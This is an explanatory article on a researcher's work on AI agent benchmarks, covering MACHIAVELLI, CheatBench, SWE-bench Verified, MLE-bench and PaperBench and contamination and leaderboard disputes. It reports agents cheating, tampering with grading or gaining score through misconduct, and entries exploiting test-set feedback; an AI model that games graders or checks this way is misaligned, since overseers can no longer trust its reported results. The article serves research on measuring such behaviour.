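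Using language models as labellers raises another problem, because a model that misunderstands a category can repeat the same error across thousands of scenes. Pan and colleagues answer that the models did better than people, but people also make mistakes on this task. Unfairness may be especially hard to label. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifier for it agreed with the benchmark's labels only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for physical harm. That could reflect inconsistent labels or the small number of examples.

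The games may also be in language models' training data, because they are fiction published by Choice of Games. Seeing a benchmark's tasks or solutions in training can inflate a model's score, a problem called contamination. For example, a model that had read a guide to a game might collect achievements without planning. LLaMA 2 earned about as many points as a random agent, which gives no sign of contamination, but a larger model could remember more. The reinforcement learning agents practise on the test games anyway, so contamination would mainly distort comparisons between language models.

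### How researchers use it now

Recent papers use MACHIAVELLI mostly to test ways of controlling agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), one such method reduced violations in the game *Pendragon Rising* from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent while keeping 76 per cent of the reward. The result is good, but it comes from ten runs of a single game. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 detect violations using the benchmark's categories, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

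CAIS researchers have become more critical of safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Basart and colleagues including Mazeika, Pan and Hendrycks, found that scores on many of them rise with a model's general capability, so a developer could present an improvement in capability as progress on safety. MACHIAVELLI looks less vulnerable to this, at least for reinforcement learning agents, because the agent that scored the most points in Mujtaba and colleagues' tests also did the most harm.

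The group's newer benchmarks test for similar misconduct in agents doing more realistic work. CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety published in September 2026, gives agents difficult assignments in areas such as mathematics and coding, along with opportunities to find hidden answers or tamper with the grading. As in MACHIAVELLI, an agent can improve its score by behaving badly, but here it does so by cheating on an actual task. By then, Chan had moved from measuring agents' conduct to measuring their capabilities, starting at OpenAI with benchmarks such as MLE-bench, which tests how well agents do machine learning engineering.

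## Measuring AI agents at OpenAI, and the move to Anthropic

Chan's website describes his OpenAI role as contract work for the Preparedness team, although the MLE-bench paper lists OpenAI as the affiliation of all twelve authors. The website gives no dates for the contract, but the first published result came out in August 2024.

The team tests for severe risks under a company policy, the Preparedness Framework. At the time, one of its risk categories was model autonomy, or what a model can do without human help. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key part of that category's "Medium" risk level. To measure this ability, the team needed tasks that a capable model could solve.

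### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark from Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, measures whether a model can solve real problems in open-source software projects by changing their code. Hidden tests check the result. Some tasks were impossible, for example because the description left out a detail that the tests required. Software developers checked tasks by hand, and OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed. Chan shared first authorship with Neil Chowdhury, James Aung, Oliver Jaffe, Dane Sherburn and Giulio Starace. Their co-authors were Jimenez, Yang, Evan Mays, Rachel Dias, Marwan Aljubeh, Mia Glaese, Leyton Ho, Tejal Patwardhan, Kevin Liu and Aleksander Madry. Chan's website dates the release to 2023, but OpenAI published it on 13 August 2024.

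Developers soon began quoting SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new models. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, citing flawed tests and contamination in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Human checking had removed many broken tasks, but it could not keep public solutions out of later models' training data. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead, but reports that the best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

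### How MLE-bench works

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on machine learning engineering, the work of preparing data, training models and fixing what goes wrong. It adapts 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a dataset, so that researchers can compare the agents' results with those of the human teams.

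Chan, Chowdhury, Jaffe, Aung, Sherburn, Mays and Starace share first authorship. They listed their names in random order, which put Chan first. The other authors are Liu, Leon Maksin, Patwardhan, Lilian Weng and Madry. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected *MLE-bench* for an oral presentation in 2025.

The team started with 5,673 finished competitions. They left out those run by Kaggle's users, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and engineers chose the 75 by hand from the remaining 586. In one, competitors predict how the molecules in an mRNA vaccine break down, and in another they look for traces of ink in ancient scrolls. The team rated a task as low complexity if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting model training time, and as high complexity if it would take more than ten. There are 22 low, 38 medium and 15 high-complexity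 tasks.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases the team held back part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set. An agent receives the competition's description, the remaining data and a computer with one graphics processor. It has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can check whether the file is valid but cannot see its score.

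The agent must train a separate model to make the predictions, because it might otherwise fill in answers it remembers from its own training. It also may not look up solutions online. A language model searches the agent's logs for violations, and a plagiarism detector compares its code with up to 50 of the top public solutions to the same competition.

MLE-bench then awards medals by Kaggle's rules, according to where the predictions would have placed on the original leaderboard:

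| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, for example, the top 150 would win at least bronze, the top 75 at least silver and the top 13 gold. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal. A perfect score would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

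### What the first agents could do

The team tested four language models and three scaffolds. A scaffold is software that gives a language model tools and prompts it to keep working as an agent.

| Model | Scaffold | Valid predictions (%) | Better than the median team (%) | Any medal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8 | 29.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 51.1 | 12.9 | 7.6 |
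| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 27.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o won about ten times as many medals with AIDE as with MLAB. AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle competitions, keeps a tree of candidate solutions and prompts the model to improve them until time runs out or the model has produced 500. With the other two scaffolds, the model often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. A low score could therefore come from a weak scaffold as well as a weak model.

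All the agents planned badly. They ran commands that used up the computer's memory, which ended the attempt, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. A second graphics processor made no clear difference to GPT-4o's results, and in the logs the team read, the agent never tried to use it. Extending the time limit to 100 hours raised GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent.

Repeated attempts helped more. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a competition and *c* of them win medals, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts would win is

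pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. An agent with two medals in sixteen attempts would have a 12.5 per cent chance with one attempt and 77 per cent with eight. Averaged over all the competitions, o1-preview's rate with eight attempts was 34.1 per cent, about double its rate with one. But this counts a success if any of the eight wins, and an agent that cannot see its test scores may not know which attempt to submit.

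### Testing for contamination

Winning solutions to Kaggle competitions are public, so a model may have read them in training. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o. They measured how familiar the model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which winners often write. For a text of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), the measure was

familiarity = (1/*T*) × Σ P(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

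which is high if the model finds the text easy to predict. GPT-4o did no better on competitions it knew well. The team also rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where they came from, and the medal rate hardly moved, at 8.4 per cent against 8.5 for the originals.

This is decent evidence that GPT-4o was not simply reciting solutions. It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because the standard errors of the two rates were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so a real difference of two points could have gone unnoticed. Changing the description also leaves the data recognisable. In early experiments, an older model, GPT-4, completed from memory several rows of a famous Kaggle dataset about the *Titanic*. Chan and colleagues said their findings offered no guarantee about future models.

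### Why measure automated AI research?

The team built MLE-bench because agents that can improve their own training code might advance AI much faster than human researchers do. Developers could then have models capable of catastrophic harm before anyone knew how to secure and control them. Chan and colleagues suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could use the benchmark when they apply their safety policies. They thought a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks.

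They also acknowledged that Kaggle competitions have a clear question, clean data and a fixed measure of success, while researchers often have to work out all three. Agents also had newer tools than many of the original human entrants. The benchmark requires a lot of computing, with one attempt at every competition taking 1,800 hours of graphics-processor time.

*PaperBench* (2025) comes closer to research. Chan wrote it with Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn, Aung, Maksin, Dias, Mays, Benjamin Kinsella, Wyatt Thompson, Johannes Heidecke, Amelia Glaese and Patwardhan, though his website does not list it. An agent receives a recent machine learning paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its results. The team and the original researchers drew up 8,316 requirements for the benchmark's 20 papers, and another language model judges whether the agent has met each one. The best agent, which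 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an average of 21 per cent. Machine learning PhDs did better than the models on the papers they tried.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents now complete without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. This broadly fits the MLE-bench team's expectations, because the best agents had by then won medals in most of the benchmark's competitions.

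### The leaderboard and its problems

OpenAI published the code for MLE-bench and let other teams submit results. These are some of the entries in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository:

| Date | Agent | Main model | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 48.2 | 9.0 | 18.7 | 22.4 |
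| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 65.2 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 48.4 |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Several models | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 |

By March 2026, Famou-Agent 2.0 had the best score in the main list, at 64.4 per cent. Both models and scaffolds had improved. When both used o1-preview, R&D-Agent scored about five points more than AIDE. Replacing o1-preview with GPT-5 added nearly thirteen more, even with half the running time.

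Disarray's higher score is not comparable, because its developers reported that it had used feedback from the test set. An agent with such feedback can try many solutions and keep the one that scores highest, so its score partly reflects selection. The medal rate of o1-preview doubled when the best of eight attempts counted, which gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The maintainers moved Disarray to a separate table.

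One GitHub user objected that this punished the teams that had been open about their methods. Leeroo's agent, for example, stayed in the main list with 50.7 per cent, although its developers' paper describes stopping a run as soon as the official grader reported a medal. Many teams had not published enough code for anyone to check what their agents had seen. Some agents could also search the web, and Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that a search could turn up the winning solution to the competition the agent was attempting.

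An entry from the company Dalpha shows how hard it is to settle such doubts. In a competition to put the parts of a programming notebook in order, its agent scored at least 0.855, just above the bronze threshold of 0.853. No other agent had scored above 0.836. Another GitHub user read Dalpha's published code and found six design choices that matched the winning human solution from 2022. The user did not accuse the company of wrongdoing, since a language model could have learned the approach in training. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung wrote for the company that the agent had not searched the web, but said it had no plans to release the full logs. The benchmark's plagiarism detector would not settle the matter either, because an agent can borrow a strategy without copying the code.

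The maintainers stopped taking new entries in late April 2026. A submission of 14 May by the GitHub user warlockee, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, cites a note of 24 April announcing the pause. On 25 April, BenMyoung thanked the maintainers for an update on the submission process and said Dalpha would wait for the new criteria. In October, Jin and colleagues still described submissions as paused to keep results fair and comparable.

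Warlockee's own entry shows why that is needed. It reports medals in 20 of the 22 low-complexity tasks, from a single run. But its list replaces a taxi-fare competition from the official set with another competition, in which the agent won gold. The entry therefore documents only 19 medals on the official 22 tasks, or 86.4 per cent.

Some of the tasks are also faulty. OpenAI lists problems with eleven competitions, and in four of them the agent's files leak information about the answers. In one, the agent must predict which requests for free pizza on Reddit succeeded, and the data includes the name of the person who gave the pizza. OpenAI put off repairs until a second version of the benchmark to keep existing results comparable. In the meantime, researchers have made their own repairs. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes corrected files for four competitions,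 including three of those with leaks. Four tasks out of 75 can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, so these leaks cannot explain the rise from 17 to over 60 per cent.

Medals are a crude measure. In a competition to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams had perfect scores of 1, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. *MLE-World* (2026) gives this example and recommends reporting the share of human entries that an agent beats, which in this case is 87.7 per cent.

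Jin and colleagues built a new benchmark to deal with one source of leaks. Their agents can draw on lessons from 148 past competitions, but not from any that the 12 test competitions could have influenced, such as a later contest in the same series. These lessons still more than doubled the agent's average score, so an agent can benefit greatly from past competitions without access to the answers. This result does not show how much of the rise on MLE-bench was legitimate, because the original entries had no such controls.

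### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

By June 2025, Chan's website listed Chan as a "Member of Technical Staff" on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. It does not give a start date or describe the work.

By then, the team had been testing Anthropic's models for some time. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton (2025) describes the team's mission as finding out whether models have critical, advanced capabilities and helping the world to prepare. Its questions include whether models can design biological weapons, carry out large cyberattacks or improve themselves. The question about self-improvement is close to the reason for MLE-bench. Heaton also says the team belongs to both the policy and research sides of the company.

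*Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, covers a year of tests on four model releases. It reports that models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity, but did not yet substantially raise national security risks. In June, the team described an experiment in which Claude ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Chan's website mentions neither project, and membership of the team is not evidence that Chan worked on them.

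According to the website, Chan's recent research aims to evaluate the capabilities of the most advanced models "to enable clear-eyed governance". Unlike the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which was about agents' conduct, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench measure how much agents can do. Regulators and companies need to know this before they can decide what precautions a model requires.
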